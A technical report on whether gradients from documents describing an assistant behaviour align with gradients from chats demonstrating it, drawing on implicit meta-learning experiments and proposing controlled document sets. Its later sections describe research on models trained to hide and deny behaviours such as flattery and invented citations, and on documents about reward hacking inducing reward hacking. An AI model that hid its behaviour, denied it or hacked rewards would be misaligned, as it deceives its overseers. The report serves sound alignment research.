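# Gradient cosine similarity between descriptions and demonstrations of a behaviour in language model training

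## Descriptions, demonstrations and the gradients they produce

Gradient cosine similarity measures how similarly two training examples push a neural network's parameters, from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Researchers use it to estimate which training data influenced a prediction and to compare data sets. This report applies it to a document that describes a behaviour and a document that demonstrates the same behaviour. If both push a language model's parameters in the same direction, training on the description is partly training on the behaviour itself. If they do not, any effect of the description on the model's behaviour needs another explanation. Little evidence has been published. One group has measured the cosine between definitions and the questions they answer, but no published work appears to have measured it for documents about how an assistant behaves.

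Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant to decline medical questions. The developer could write a *description*, a training document that states what a behaviour is without showing it, such as "The assistant does not answer medical questions. When a user asks one, it politely declines." The developer could also write a *demonstration*, a training document in which the assistant carries the behaviour out. An example is a short chat that never states the rule, in which a user asks what to take for an earache and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that."

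Meinke and Evans (2023) use the same two terms in *Tell, Don't Show*, with material similar to this example. Their demonstrations are chats in which the assistant refuses to advise on an infected ear but helps with a broken chair. Their descriptions are bare statements that chatbots should, or should not, answer questions about some body part or object. The mixture also occurs outside experiments. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that the text language models learn from already includes papers, code and posts about how people train and test such models.

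### Loss, gradient and step

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of the reply about the earache, so the loss there is 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The loss on a document is the average over its tokens or, for a chat, sometimes over the assistant's reply alone.

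The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama-2 7B Chat, the model in Meinke and Evans's medical experiment, has about seven billion. The derivative of a document's loss with respect to one parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The vector of these derivatives, one per parameter, is the document's *per-example gradient*. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

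Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient. Each gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small positive number η, called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Meinke and Evans used a learning rate of 0.00001.

The description and the demonstration train the model to make quite different predictions. A step on the description raises the probability of "medical" after "The assistant does not answer". A step on the demonstration raises the probability of "Sorry" after a question about an earache. The two texts share almost no words, so if their gradients agree, it must be because some parameters serve both predictions. Gradients from two demonstrations can agree much more easily. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes a set-up in which every example of a class trains the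 model toward the same single token, so the gradients line up and add. Similarly, two refusals that open with "Sorry" can be expected to have similar gradients just because they share that opening, whatever the user asked.

### What a step on the description does to the demonstration

Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $L_{\text{desc}}$ and $L_{\text{dem}}$ for the losses on the two documents, and $g_{\text{desc}}$ and $g_{\text{dem}}$ for their gradients at $\theta$. One gradient step on the description gives new parameters

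$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{desc}}.$$

The step is small, so a straight-line (first-order) approximation gives the loss on the demonstration at the new parameters:

$$L_{\text{dem}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{dem}}(\theta) + g_{\text{dem}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta).$$

The dot is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Since $\theta' - \theta$ is just $-\eta\, g_{\text{desc}}$, the change in the loss on the demonstration is

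$$\Delta L_{\text{dem}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{dem}} \cdot g_{\text{desc}}.$$

*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) interprets the factor $-\eta\, g_{\text{desc}}$ as the parameter change caused by the training document, and the factor $g_{\text{dem}}$ as how the loss on the other document responds to such a change.

A dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

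$$\Delta L_{\text{dem}} \approx -\eta\, \|g_{\text{dem}}\|\, \|g_{\text{desc}}\| \cos(g_{\text{dem}}, g_{\text{desc}}).$$

The last factor is the *gradient cosine*, the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

We can illustrate this with made-up numbers for a model with three parameters. Let the gradient of the description be (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and let η be 0.01. The table gives three possible gradients for the demonstration, each also of length 3.

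| Gradient of the demonstration | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Gradient cosine | Change in the demonstration's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | -0.08 |
| (1, 2, -2) | 2 + 2 - 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (-2, 2, -1) | -4 + 2 - 2 = -4 | -4/9 ≈ -0.44 | +0.04 |

A training step on the description makes the refusal more probable with the gradient in the top row, even though the model has seen no refusal, and less probable with the gradient in the bottom row. In the middle row, the two gradients have the same sign on the first two parameters and opposite signs on the third, and their contributions to the dot product cancel exactly. The cosine can therefore be zero even when both documents act on the same parameters.

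The dot product is the same whichever vector comes first, so to first order, a gradient step on the demonstration lowers the description's loss by as much as a step on the description with the same learning rate lowers the demonstration's loss.

Doubling the gradient in the top row to (2, 4, 4) increases its length to 6 and the dot product to 16, and the change in loss becomes -0.16, but the cosine stays at 0.89. The cosine is therefore preferable when the question is about direction. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats the earlier observation that a few outlier training examples have very large gradients, so dot products overstate their influence, and that dividing by the lengths can help. However, the cosine alone does not give the size of the change in loss, and two documents with a cosine of 0.89 may barely affect each other if both gradients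 are short.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a method called TracIn on this derivation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and they tested the straight-line approximation. Using a handwritten-digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss, step by step, for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. This supports the mathematics, though the network was tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-2 7B.

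The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient before the step. Garima and colleagues note that the formula has to change for such optimisers. The formula also describes only a single step. A training run takes many steps, and both gradients change as the parameters move, so a cosine measured at one setting of the parameters describes only that point in training. TracIn therefore adds up one dot product for every step that used the training document.

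The remaining limit, which matters most for descriptions and demonstrations, is that the formula concerns the loss on the whole demonstration. That loss can fall because the model gets better at predicting chat layout or polite phrasing, without any change in how readily it refuses. The form of a text can strongly affect its gradient. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.94 between question-answer sets on different material, but at most 0.26 between question-answer pairs and documents from the same data set.

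### Two accounts of how a description could change behaviour

Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change what it does. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on statements about invented chatbots, for instance that one named Pangolin answers in German. The training set contained no sample answers from Pangolin, but a model prompted to reply as Pangolin could do so in German, provided that the set had included many paraphrases of each statement. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, also found that GPT-4o came to display a chatbot's characteristic behaviour more fully during later training if it had first been trained on descriptions of that behaviour.

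This ability is called *out-of-context reasoning*. The model uses information from its training documents that is not in the prompt, without writing out reasoning steps. Berglund and colleagues described it as recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time, which nearly builds one explanation into the definition. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, requires only that the conclusion take non-trivial reasoning and that this reasoning be absent from the context window (the text available to the model). The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer or during training.

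That leaves two accounts of the assistant that has learned from a description to decline medical questions.

On the *training-time account*, training on the description itself changes the parameters that produce the behaviour. When a user later mentions an earache, the model is already more inclined to answer "Sorry" and has no rule to look up. Such a change might resemble the one Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In several out-of-context tasks, they found that fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. One such vector made a model favour risky options and also describe itself as risky. But they trained on examples, such as individual risky choices, so their result does not establish that training on a description would produce this kind of change.

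On the *retrieval account*, the model stores the description as a fact, then retrieves and applies it when answering. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) give the most detailed version in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. In their example, a model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and can then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo as a weight change in certain components. At test time, components before these use "John Doe" to look up the link, and components after them turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". *Dynamic Weight Grafting* separates two routes for such a lookup, one active while the model processes the name and the other just before it produces the answer. Both papers deal with facts about people and places. To extend the account to the medical case, one would have to assume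 that some components retrieve the stored rule when the model is asked about an earache, and that later ones turn the rule into a refusal. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

Meinke and Evans asked whether the model reasons at inference or during fine-tuning, and left the question to future work. They did say the simplest possibility is that the model memorises the statements and recalls them at an intermediate layer. Their training-time option is also weaker than the account above, because the model derives a conclusion during fine-tuning but may still have to retrieve it later.

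The accounts can both be partly true. In the December 2023 talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans considered a question that depends on a long chain of premises. He argued that a model is very unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises one after another within a single answer, but that it might have combined them during training and need to retrieve only the result. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), which measured gradient alignment on definitions and questions, also treats alignment and retrieval as compatible hypotheses. Alignment would explain why training favours an outcome, and retrieval would explain how the parameters represent it.

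The gradient cosine seems to offer a test between two accounts of what training on a description does. If it acts on the parameters that produce refusals, the description's gradient should point partly the same way as the gradient of a refusal, and the cosine should be clearly positive. If training on the description only stores a fact, while training on the demonstration strengthens the tendency to refuse elsewhere in the network, the cosine should be near zero. The measurement requires no retraining, only the two gradients at one setting of the parameters.

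The claim that the cosine is such a test needs an argument, and the derivation gives a reason to doubt it. A positive dot product means that a small gradient step on the description lowers the loss on the demonstration. The loss would also fall if the step stored a fact and the model could already retrieve facts of that kind, so a positive cosine is also consistent with the retrieval account.

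## A direct measurement: definitions and the questions they answer

The closest published measurement is in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). They studied whether a language model absorbs a statement more readily when it looks reliable, using facts about people rather than the behaviour of an assistant. An early workshop version, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, already proposed two explanations, one based on gradient alignment (gradients that point in similar directions) and one based on how models store knowledge. The final version appeared in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

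### Reliable and unreliable definitions

The training data has six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced each name with an alias, a random string of characters, so "When was Cleopatra born?" became "When was xyz born?" They also blurred most dates to a century or decade, because an exact birth date could reveal the person without a definition.

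A definition links an alias to a person. It consists of a tag, the alias and the person's name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag is one of two random strings that mean nothing to the model at the start. Definitions and question-answer pairs are separate training documents, so the model never sees a definition beside a question it would help to answer. A definition is like a description because it only states a fact, while a question-answer pair is like a demonstration because its answer uses the fact without stating it.

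In the first of two training stages, definitions with one tag (the "reliable" tag) named the right person, and definitions with the other (the "unreliable" tag) named the wrong one. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers place abc in the UK. The second stage introduced new aliases with definitions only, all of them correct, whichever tag they carried.

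| Stage | Tag | People | Person named in the definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable | 1,000 | Right | Yes |
| One | Unreliable | 1,000 | Wrong | Yes |
| Two | Reliable | 400 | Right | No |
| Two | Unreliable | 400 | Right | No |

The other 1,200 people served as comparison groups without definitions.

The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new random assignment of people to groups. After stage two, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The gap was wider when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call this effect implicit meta-learning. During stage one the model learned to make more use of documents with the reliable tag, and it kept doing so in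 stage two, where no training question rewarded it.

The model's training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags, but the definitions with one tag had more effect on its answers. A low loss on a description is therefore poor evidence that training on it has changed anything else about the model.

The effect depends on how well the tag predicts accuracy. When half the stage-one definitions with each tag were right, the tag had no effect. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right ones with the unreliable tag.

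### How they compared the gradients

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that stage one had changed the gradients so that a step on a reliable definition also moves the model toward the right answers about its alias. If so, the gradients of a reliable definition and its questions should be more aligned than those of an unreliable definition and its questions. They tested this during stage one on the stage-two aliases, so the model had not yet trained on any of the definitions or questions being compared.

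For a group of $n$ definitions with $k$ questions each, they computed the average

$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,\,j} \rho(d_i,\, q_{ij}),$$

where $d_i$ is the gradient of definition $i$ and $q_{ij}$ is the gradient of the $j$-th question-answer pair about the same alias.

Each token in a document has its own loss and so its own gradient, and the document's gradient is the average of these gradients. For a question-answer pair, the average includes the question's tokens as well as the answer's. The derivatives for all the model's parameters go into a single vector, with no separation by layer.

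The function ρ takes two such vectors and returns their cosine or another measure of alignment. The sum runs over every question about every alias in the group, and dividing by $nk$ turns it into an average. With 400 people per tag and six questions about each, a full average covers 2,400 comparisons.

### Results on three metrics

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried three versions of ρ: the cosine, the dot product and the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients. Over 10 seeds, the cosine and the dot product were both higher for the reliable tag. They plot these results without giving values in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

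The squared distance did not agree. It should be smaller where gradients are more aligned, but it was about the same for both tags or larger for the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the length of the gradients, which was greater for reliable definitions. The squared distance depends on length as well as direction:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b.$$

The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how the reliable tag can have the higher cosine and dot product but also the larger distance.

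| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the definition's gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Length of the question's gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dot product | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared distance | 9 + 4 - 2.4 = 10.6 | 4 + 1 - 0.4 = 4.6 |

This explanation works, but it weakens the dot product result, because the dot product also depends on the gradients' lengths. The claim that the gradients point in more similar directions therefore rests on the cosine.

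Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that the gradients of the *questions* also appear longer in the reliable group. This is unexpected, because the questions contain no tag, people were assigned to the groups at random, and the model had not yet trained on either group's definitions. The difference may be noise, or the groups may have differed in some way that the paper does not describe. A difference in length cannot by itself change a cosine, but because this one is unexplained, it would be useful to have more seeds and the actual values.

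They also measured the stage-one aliases over 5 seeds, and all three metrics favoured the reliable tag. This comparison is less informative because the unreliable definitions in stage one name the wrong person, so we would expect their gradients to fit the answers badly whatever the model had learned about tags. In stage two, the definitions are correct for both tags, so the tag is the only systematic difference.

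### What the comparison between tags controls for

A definition and its questions share an alias, so both train the model to predict the later characters of "xyz" from the earlier ones. This alone could make their gradients similar. But this overlap, the layout of the documents and the style of the questions are the same for both tags, so they cannot explain why the cosine is higher for one of them.

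Even if we knew the exact level of the cosine for the reliable tag, we could not tell how much of it came from the link between xyz and Cleopatra and how much from the shared string. To find out, we would also have to compare definitions with questions about *other* aliases, but the formula only compares a definition with its own questions.

Such mismatched pairs would also help to interpret the difference between tags. Stage one may have taught the model to process anything after the reliable tag roughly as it processes questions. The definition of xyz would then align better with every question in the data set, including questions about people who have nothing to do with Cleopatra. This would produce the higher cosine that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found for the reliable tag, but the extra alignment would not be specific to the fact in the definition.

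They say they wanted to compare all pairs of documents but ran out of memory. A gradient for a model with 2.8 billion parameters takes about 11 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so even a processor with 80 gigabytes can hold only a few at once. A mismatched baseline would not have needed all pairs, though. Comparing each definition with six questions about one other alias would have taken about the same computing resources as the measurement they made.

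An anonymous, self-published web page, *The gradient-content probe*, describes a design that includes this control. It compares the gradients of paired documents, using 200 pairs that state the same fact and 71,797 pairs that state different facts. The documents in each pair come from different genres, so a difference between the two sets cannot come from genre. The page is weak evidence, but the design is sound.

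Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments on word order suggest another control. They tested every possible order of the tag, alias and name. When the name came before the alias, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the tag no longer affected how well the model could name the person behind an alias. This fits the *reversal curse*, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They report no gradient measurements for the reversed orders, but these would be useful because a reversed definition contains the same words as the original. If the difference in cosine between the tags disappeared along with the effect on answers, that would be good evidence that the cosine tracks transfer. If the difference remained, something other than transfer must produce it.

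### Why training might align gradients

The tags start out as meaningless strings, so a real difference between them in alignment has to come from training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the difference comes from a bias in stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking each training step on a small random batch of documents. They cite Nichol and colleagues (2018), who found that taking several such steps in a row tends to align gradients. They also cite Smith and colleagues (2021), who found that the method favours parameters at which gradients vary little from batch to batch, and more strongly so when batches are smaller.

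A short calculation shows where such a bias can come from. Suppose training takes a step on document $a$ and then a step on document $b$. By the second step the parameters have moved by $-\eta g_a$, so the gradient of $b$ is no longer $g_b$ but approximately $g_b - \eta H_b g_a$. Here $H_b$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $b$'s loss, which gives the change in $b$'s gradient as the parameters move. Together the two steps move the parameters by

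$$-\eta\,(g_a + g_b) + \eta^2 H_b\, g_a.$$

If the two orders are equally likely, the last term averages to

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_b\, g_a + H_a\, g_b) = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_a \cdot g_b).$$

This term points in the direction that increases the dot product of the two gradients fastest. Taking separate steps therefore lowers both losses and also pushes the model slightly toward parameters where that dot product is larger. A single step of the same total size on both documents together does not include this term.

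This push toward alignment acts on definitions with either tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues hypothesise that aligning a correct definition with its questions raises the training loss less than aligning a wrong one. For example, a training step on the wrong definition "abc is Socrates" makes it harder to predict that abc lived in the UK, so reducing the loss works against aligning the two. By the end of stage one, the gradients are more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, and new definitions with that tag benefit.

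The squared distance results only partly support this hypothesis. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included this metric because Smith and colleagues' result concerns the variance of a set of gradients, which is half the average squared distance between them. So the metric closest to the theory is the one that did not favour the reliable tag on the new aliases. This is less damaging because the metric did favour the reliable tag on the stage-one aliases, where the bias would act directly.

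Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea by varying the batch size. If the bias weakens as batches grow, implicit meta-learning should weaken too. In Pythia-2.8B, the advantage of the reliable tag did shrink with larger batches, and it effectively disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the training data. But the model's performance on every group of questions fell as well. A model that learns less from all its documents will also show a smaller gap between two kinds of document, whatever happens to its gradients, so they accept that the test is inconclusive. A second series with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, showed broadly the same trend over 5 seeds, with a possible reversal at a batch size of 32, the small end of the range.

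The batch-size test also measured the model's answers rather than its gradients. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that stage one makes the gradients of reliable definitions and questions more similar "for smaller batch sizes", but the paper's text does not describe a comparison of cosines across batch sizes, which would test the hypothesis more directly. They conclude in the paper that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, and that it is unclear what causes the alignment.

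### The selective retrieval hypothesis

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also considered a version of the retrieval account, which they called *selective retrieval*. Under this hypothesis, the model stores reliable and unreliable definitions slightly differently. In stage one, it learns to retrieve the reliable ones when it answers questions, because they help. It then stores new definitions near old ones with the same tag, so it keeps retrieving those with the reliable tag more often.

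If the model chooses between definitions in this way while it answers, its internal activations might contain information about the tag. The researchers looked for this information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. After stage one, they gave the model questions about aliases and trained one probe to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried, and another to predict whether the alias had a definition. They tested the probes on aliases that were not in the probes' training data, and guessing would have been right half the time.

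Both probes failed when definitions used the usual order (tag, alias, name) and succeeded when the alias came first (alias, tag, name). This is probably because a definition such as "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" trains the model to predict the tag from the alias, so the model associates later mentions of xyz with the tag. When the tag comes first, the model never has to predict it from the alias.

Implicit meta-learning occurred in both orders, so the model evidently does not need to recover the tag at test time to favour reliable definitions. In their 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the selective retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". A linear probe's failure is only some evidence against it, since the activations could hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest a revised version, in which the model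 retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored, and gets noise if there is nothing there. A probe should then probably be able to tell the noise from a real definition, but it could not.

The probes measure how the model treats the tag, but they don't show how it gets from xyz to Cleopatra. The model may still retrieve that link when it answers. In that case, the tag would have had its effect earlier, during training, by changing how usefully the model stored the link.

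### From tagged facts to descriptions of behaviour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment in a model that was learning from 1,000 reliable definitions and from questions they helped to answer. Their result is evidence that training can create a difference in alignment. It does not establish that the gradients of a description and a demonstration would align in a model without such training. The definitions also state who someone is, and no answer in the data set requires the model to adopt a policy, such as declining a whole category of requests.

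One of their smaller experiments comes closer to an ordinary description. They skipped stage one and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", so the model had to rely on what it already knew about English. It absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the test question asked for the person's name, but not when it asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. The equivalent for the medical assistant would be a model that can state the rule about medical questions but is no more likely to follow it. For this experiment they report only the model's answers, not gradient cosines.

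## Building descriptions and demonstrations that can be compared

To measure gradient cosines for an assistant's behaviour, a researcher first has to write descriptions and demonstrations of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could use one template for definitions and another for questions, but an ordinary article about an assistant and a chat with it differ in layout, length, tone and vocabulary. They may also share words such as "earache". Form and shared words both affect the cosine, so the collection needs *control pairs*, which are descriptions and demonstrations that share layout or words but not the behaviour.

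### The documents for one behaviour

The table gives a short sample of each document for the medical-refusal behaviour.

| Document | Sample | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person description in an article | "The assistant does not answer medical questions. When a user asks one, it politely declines." | The main one, with the refusal in a chat |
| First-person statement | "I do not answer medical questions. When a user asks one, I politely decline." | Whether it matters who is speaking |
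| Description as a chat answer | A user asks how the assistant treats medical questions. The reply is the third-person description, word for word. | Description with demonstration, both as chats |
| Demonstration in a chat | A user asks what to take for an earache. The assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." | The main one, with the third-person description |
| Demonstration in an article | "Our reporter asked what to take for an earache. 'Sorry, I can't help with that,' the assistant replied." | Description with demonstration, both as articles |
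| Description of the opposite | "The assistant answers medical questions. When a user asks one, it gives practical advice." | Whether the refusal fits one description better than the other |
| Demonstration of the opposite | The same earache question, with the reply "A painkiller such as ibuprofen usually helps." | Whether the description fits the refusal better than the advice |
| Description of an unrelated behaviour | "The assistant gives distances in miles. When a user asks how far away a place is, it uses miles." | The level to expect when the refusal has no behaviour in common with the description |
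| Demonstration of an unrelated behaviour | A user asks how far York is from Leeds. The assistant replies, "About 25 miles." | The same level, starting from the medical description |

Including a description in a chat and a demonstration in an article separates a document's form (chat or article) from its kind (description or demonstration). A researcher can then pair each description with each demonstration. The next table lists what the two documents in each pair have in common.

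| | Description in an article | Description as a chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration in a chat** | Behaviour | Behaviour and chat layout |
| **Demonstration in an article** | Behaviour and article layout | Behaviour |

If layout produces most of the similarity, the two pairs that share a layout will have high cosines and the other two low ones. If the behaviour contributes, all four cosines should fall when the miles description replaces the medical one. Some differences in form remain despite the crossing, because even in a chat the description is a statement of policy and the demonstration is an apology.

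The documents about the opposite behaviour test whether the gradients depend on what the assistant does or only on the subject. If the description of declining aligns as well with the ibuprofen answer as with the refusal, the medical topic probably explains the similarity.

The miles example is a distant comparison, so a closer one is also useful, such as an assistant that declines tax questions. Its demonstration can use the same reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." If the medical description aligns as well with the tax refusal as with the medical one, a training step on that description may make the model more likely to refuse in general, but there is no evidence of an effect specific to medicine.

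First-person statements need a separate set because an assistant's replies are also in the first person. "I do not answer" and "I can't help" both train the model to follow "I" with a negative, and this overlap alone could raise the cosine similarity between their gradients.

Software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning may be an unreliable way to choose control documents, because texts that it scores as similar can have quite different gradients. For 500 pairs of texts, *GradientSpace* (2025) compared the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent the texts) with the similarity of their gradients in Llama 2 7B and found a poor correlation, though it measured gradients for only a small set of added weights. Editing one document into another, as in the table, at least makes it clear which words have changed.

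### Rules for borderline documents

Many real documents both describe and demonstrate a behaviour. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) distinguishes descriptions from demonstrations by whether the text shows a procedure running on concrete inputs. By the same test, a document about an assistant should count as a description only if it never pairs a particular request with the assistant's response.

Suppose a document gives the rule about medical questions and then adds, "Asked about an earache, it says, 'Sorry, I can't help with that.'" The added example is a short demonstration that contributes to the document's gradient, so the researcher should delete it or leave the document out. A milder case is a document that reports only that a user asked about an earache and the assistant declined. It doesn't quote the assistant, but it still pairs a request with a response. The researcher should put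 such documents in a separate set and report the results with and without them.

A news report that quotes a transcript is a demonstration in article form, provided it doesn't also state the rule. It couldn't have a headline such as "Assistant refuses medical questions", because that states the rule.

Descriptions of the opposite behaviour should state what the assistant does, as "The assistant answers medical questions" does. Negated descriptions, such as "It is false that the assistant declines medical questions", should form their own set, because a model trained on them may learn the claim they negate. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that told an invented story, such as Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models then answered questions as if the story were true.

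A set of negated descriptions is a useful control. *Research note on negated reward hacking*, an informal report on a project of a few days, describes one way to build it. A language model added warnings to the start and end of existing documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, leaving the text in between unchanged. If a demonstration's gradient aligns equally well with those of the plain and negated versions, the cosine reflects what the document mentions more than what it asserts.

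Another control is a description of a different agent, such as "The receptionist does not answer medical questions". It states the same behaviour in nearly the same words, but gives the assistant no reason to behave differently. This control works only if it is clear which agent the demonstration shows. If the description uses an invented name for the assistant, the chat can begin with an instruction that gives the model that name. The documents about opposite and unrelated behaviours then need the name too, because a shared name could raise the cosine, as a shared alias could in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data.

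### Finding hidden demonstrations

Tens of thousands of descriptions are too many to check for refusals by hand. A search for quotation marks, speaker labels and phrases such as "I can't help" will find the obvious cases. For the rest, a language model can extract every passage that gives the assistant's own words or pairs a request with a response.

A second model can then score the extracted passages, using a prompt that could be adapted from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours. In the original prompt, a language model reads a description of a behaviour and a conversation, then gives a score from 0 (no evidence of the behaviour) to 10 (overwhelming evidence). When testing their own models, Sheshadri and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as showing the behaviour. Because the prompt was written for conversations, a whole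 article might score highly just because it states the rule, so it is safer to score only the extracted passages.

The researcher should also test the check itself, by planting refusals in a hundred clean descriptions and counting how many it misses.

The demonstrations need the reverse check, to make sure they don't also describe the behaviour. "Sorry, I don't answer medical questions" is a refusal, but it also states the rule in almost the same words as the description, so the gradient similarity between the two would partly reflect their shared wording. This is why the sample refusals above contain only "I can't help with that."

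For some behaviours, a short program can replace the second model. Imran and colleagues scored one invented chatbot, Axolotl, by the proportion of words in its answers that began with a vowel. They also trained on seven sets of answers in which this habit became steadily stronger from one set to the next. Sets like these could provide a further test, since a cosine that reflects the behaviour should rise as the demonstrations become clearer. However, Axolotl's behaviour is defined by its wording, so no control can change the behaviour while keeping the wording fixed. Declining medical questions avoids this problem, because the same reply can demonstrate the behaviour when the question is medical but not when it is about something else.

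### Generating descriptions in bulk

Most large sets of descriptions come from *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, one language model writes many documents that resemble ordinary articles or reports and treat a chosen claim as true, and developers then train another model on them. Measuring gradients requires the documents but not the finetuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues started from a short description of each behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 expanded it into about ten key facts and a fictional background story in which researchers discover the behaviour in an invented model called PRISM-4. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then wrote 40,000 documents from the story and the facts. For the medical assistant, the story might be that a software company released it in 2025 and testers noticed its refusals. Two of the facts might be that it declines questions about symptoms and that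 it declines questions about drug doses.

The prompt for the story and facts asks for several specific ways the behaviour has appeared. This makes the behaviour vivid, but the resulting text may include reports of particular requests and responses, which are not pure descriptions under the rule above. A researcher who wants pure descriptions should ask for general statements and forbid sample exchanges.

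Hu, Wright and colleagues used the method in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* to describe opposite behaviours. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training by violating the intent of a request. In one set of documents, the AI model Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and in the other it never does. Hu and colleagues based the sets on four parallel pairs of facts, and checked that words related to reward hacking and machine learning were about equally frequent in both. They say the documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and they released both sets.

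The sets are not perfectly matched, because the one in which Claude hacks drew on three additional facts and has 149.9 million tokens, against 92.3 million for the other. A fair comparison would leave out the documents based on those facts. The sets also share an assumption. One of the facts in the set without hacking is that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so some of its documents discuss maximising reward too. Descriptions of the medical assistant could have the same problem if one set said that it declines in order to keep users safe and the other said that it answers for the same reason, because both would teach that the assistant puts safety first.

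Hu and colleagues also released responses from several versions of the model to a common set of tasks. Some of these could serve as demonstrations of hacking and of its opposite on the same prompts. But demonstrations of hacking would be scarce, because even the version trained to expect hacking did it in fewer than one response in ten.

### Descriptions and demonstrations in AuditBench

AuditBench is the closest existing match to the design above, because it has descriptions and demonstrations of the same 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and withholding information that might help someone harm animals, but not refusing medical questions.

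For the demonstrations, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a version of Claude to act as PRISM-4 and show the behaviour. Another model then held short conversations with it, based on 3,000 scenarios per behaviour. Some scenarios are deliberately borderline and the behaviour may not appear in them, so a researcher would have to score the conversations and keep only clear demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also generated 3,000 general conversations per behaviour, but these start from different prompts, so they cannot serve as demonstrations of the opposite behaviour.

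Under the instructions, PRISM-4 must never acknowledge the behaviour, which should keep most statements of the rule out of the demonstrations. However, PRISM-4 also denies its behaviour in the descriptions. Both kinds of document may therefore share a second behaviour, denial, which could make a description of flattery align with a demonstration of invented citations.

AuditBench has no first-person statements, descriptions of the opposite behaviour or crossed forms. A researcher could make the first two by editing its documents. A model without the hidden instructions could produce demonstrations of the opposite behaviour by answering the same opening messages.

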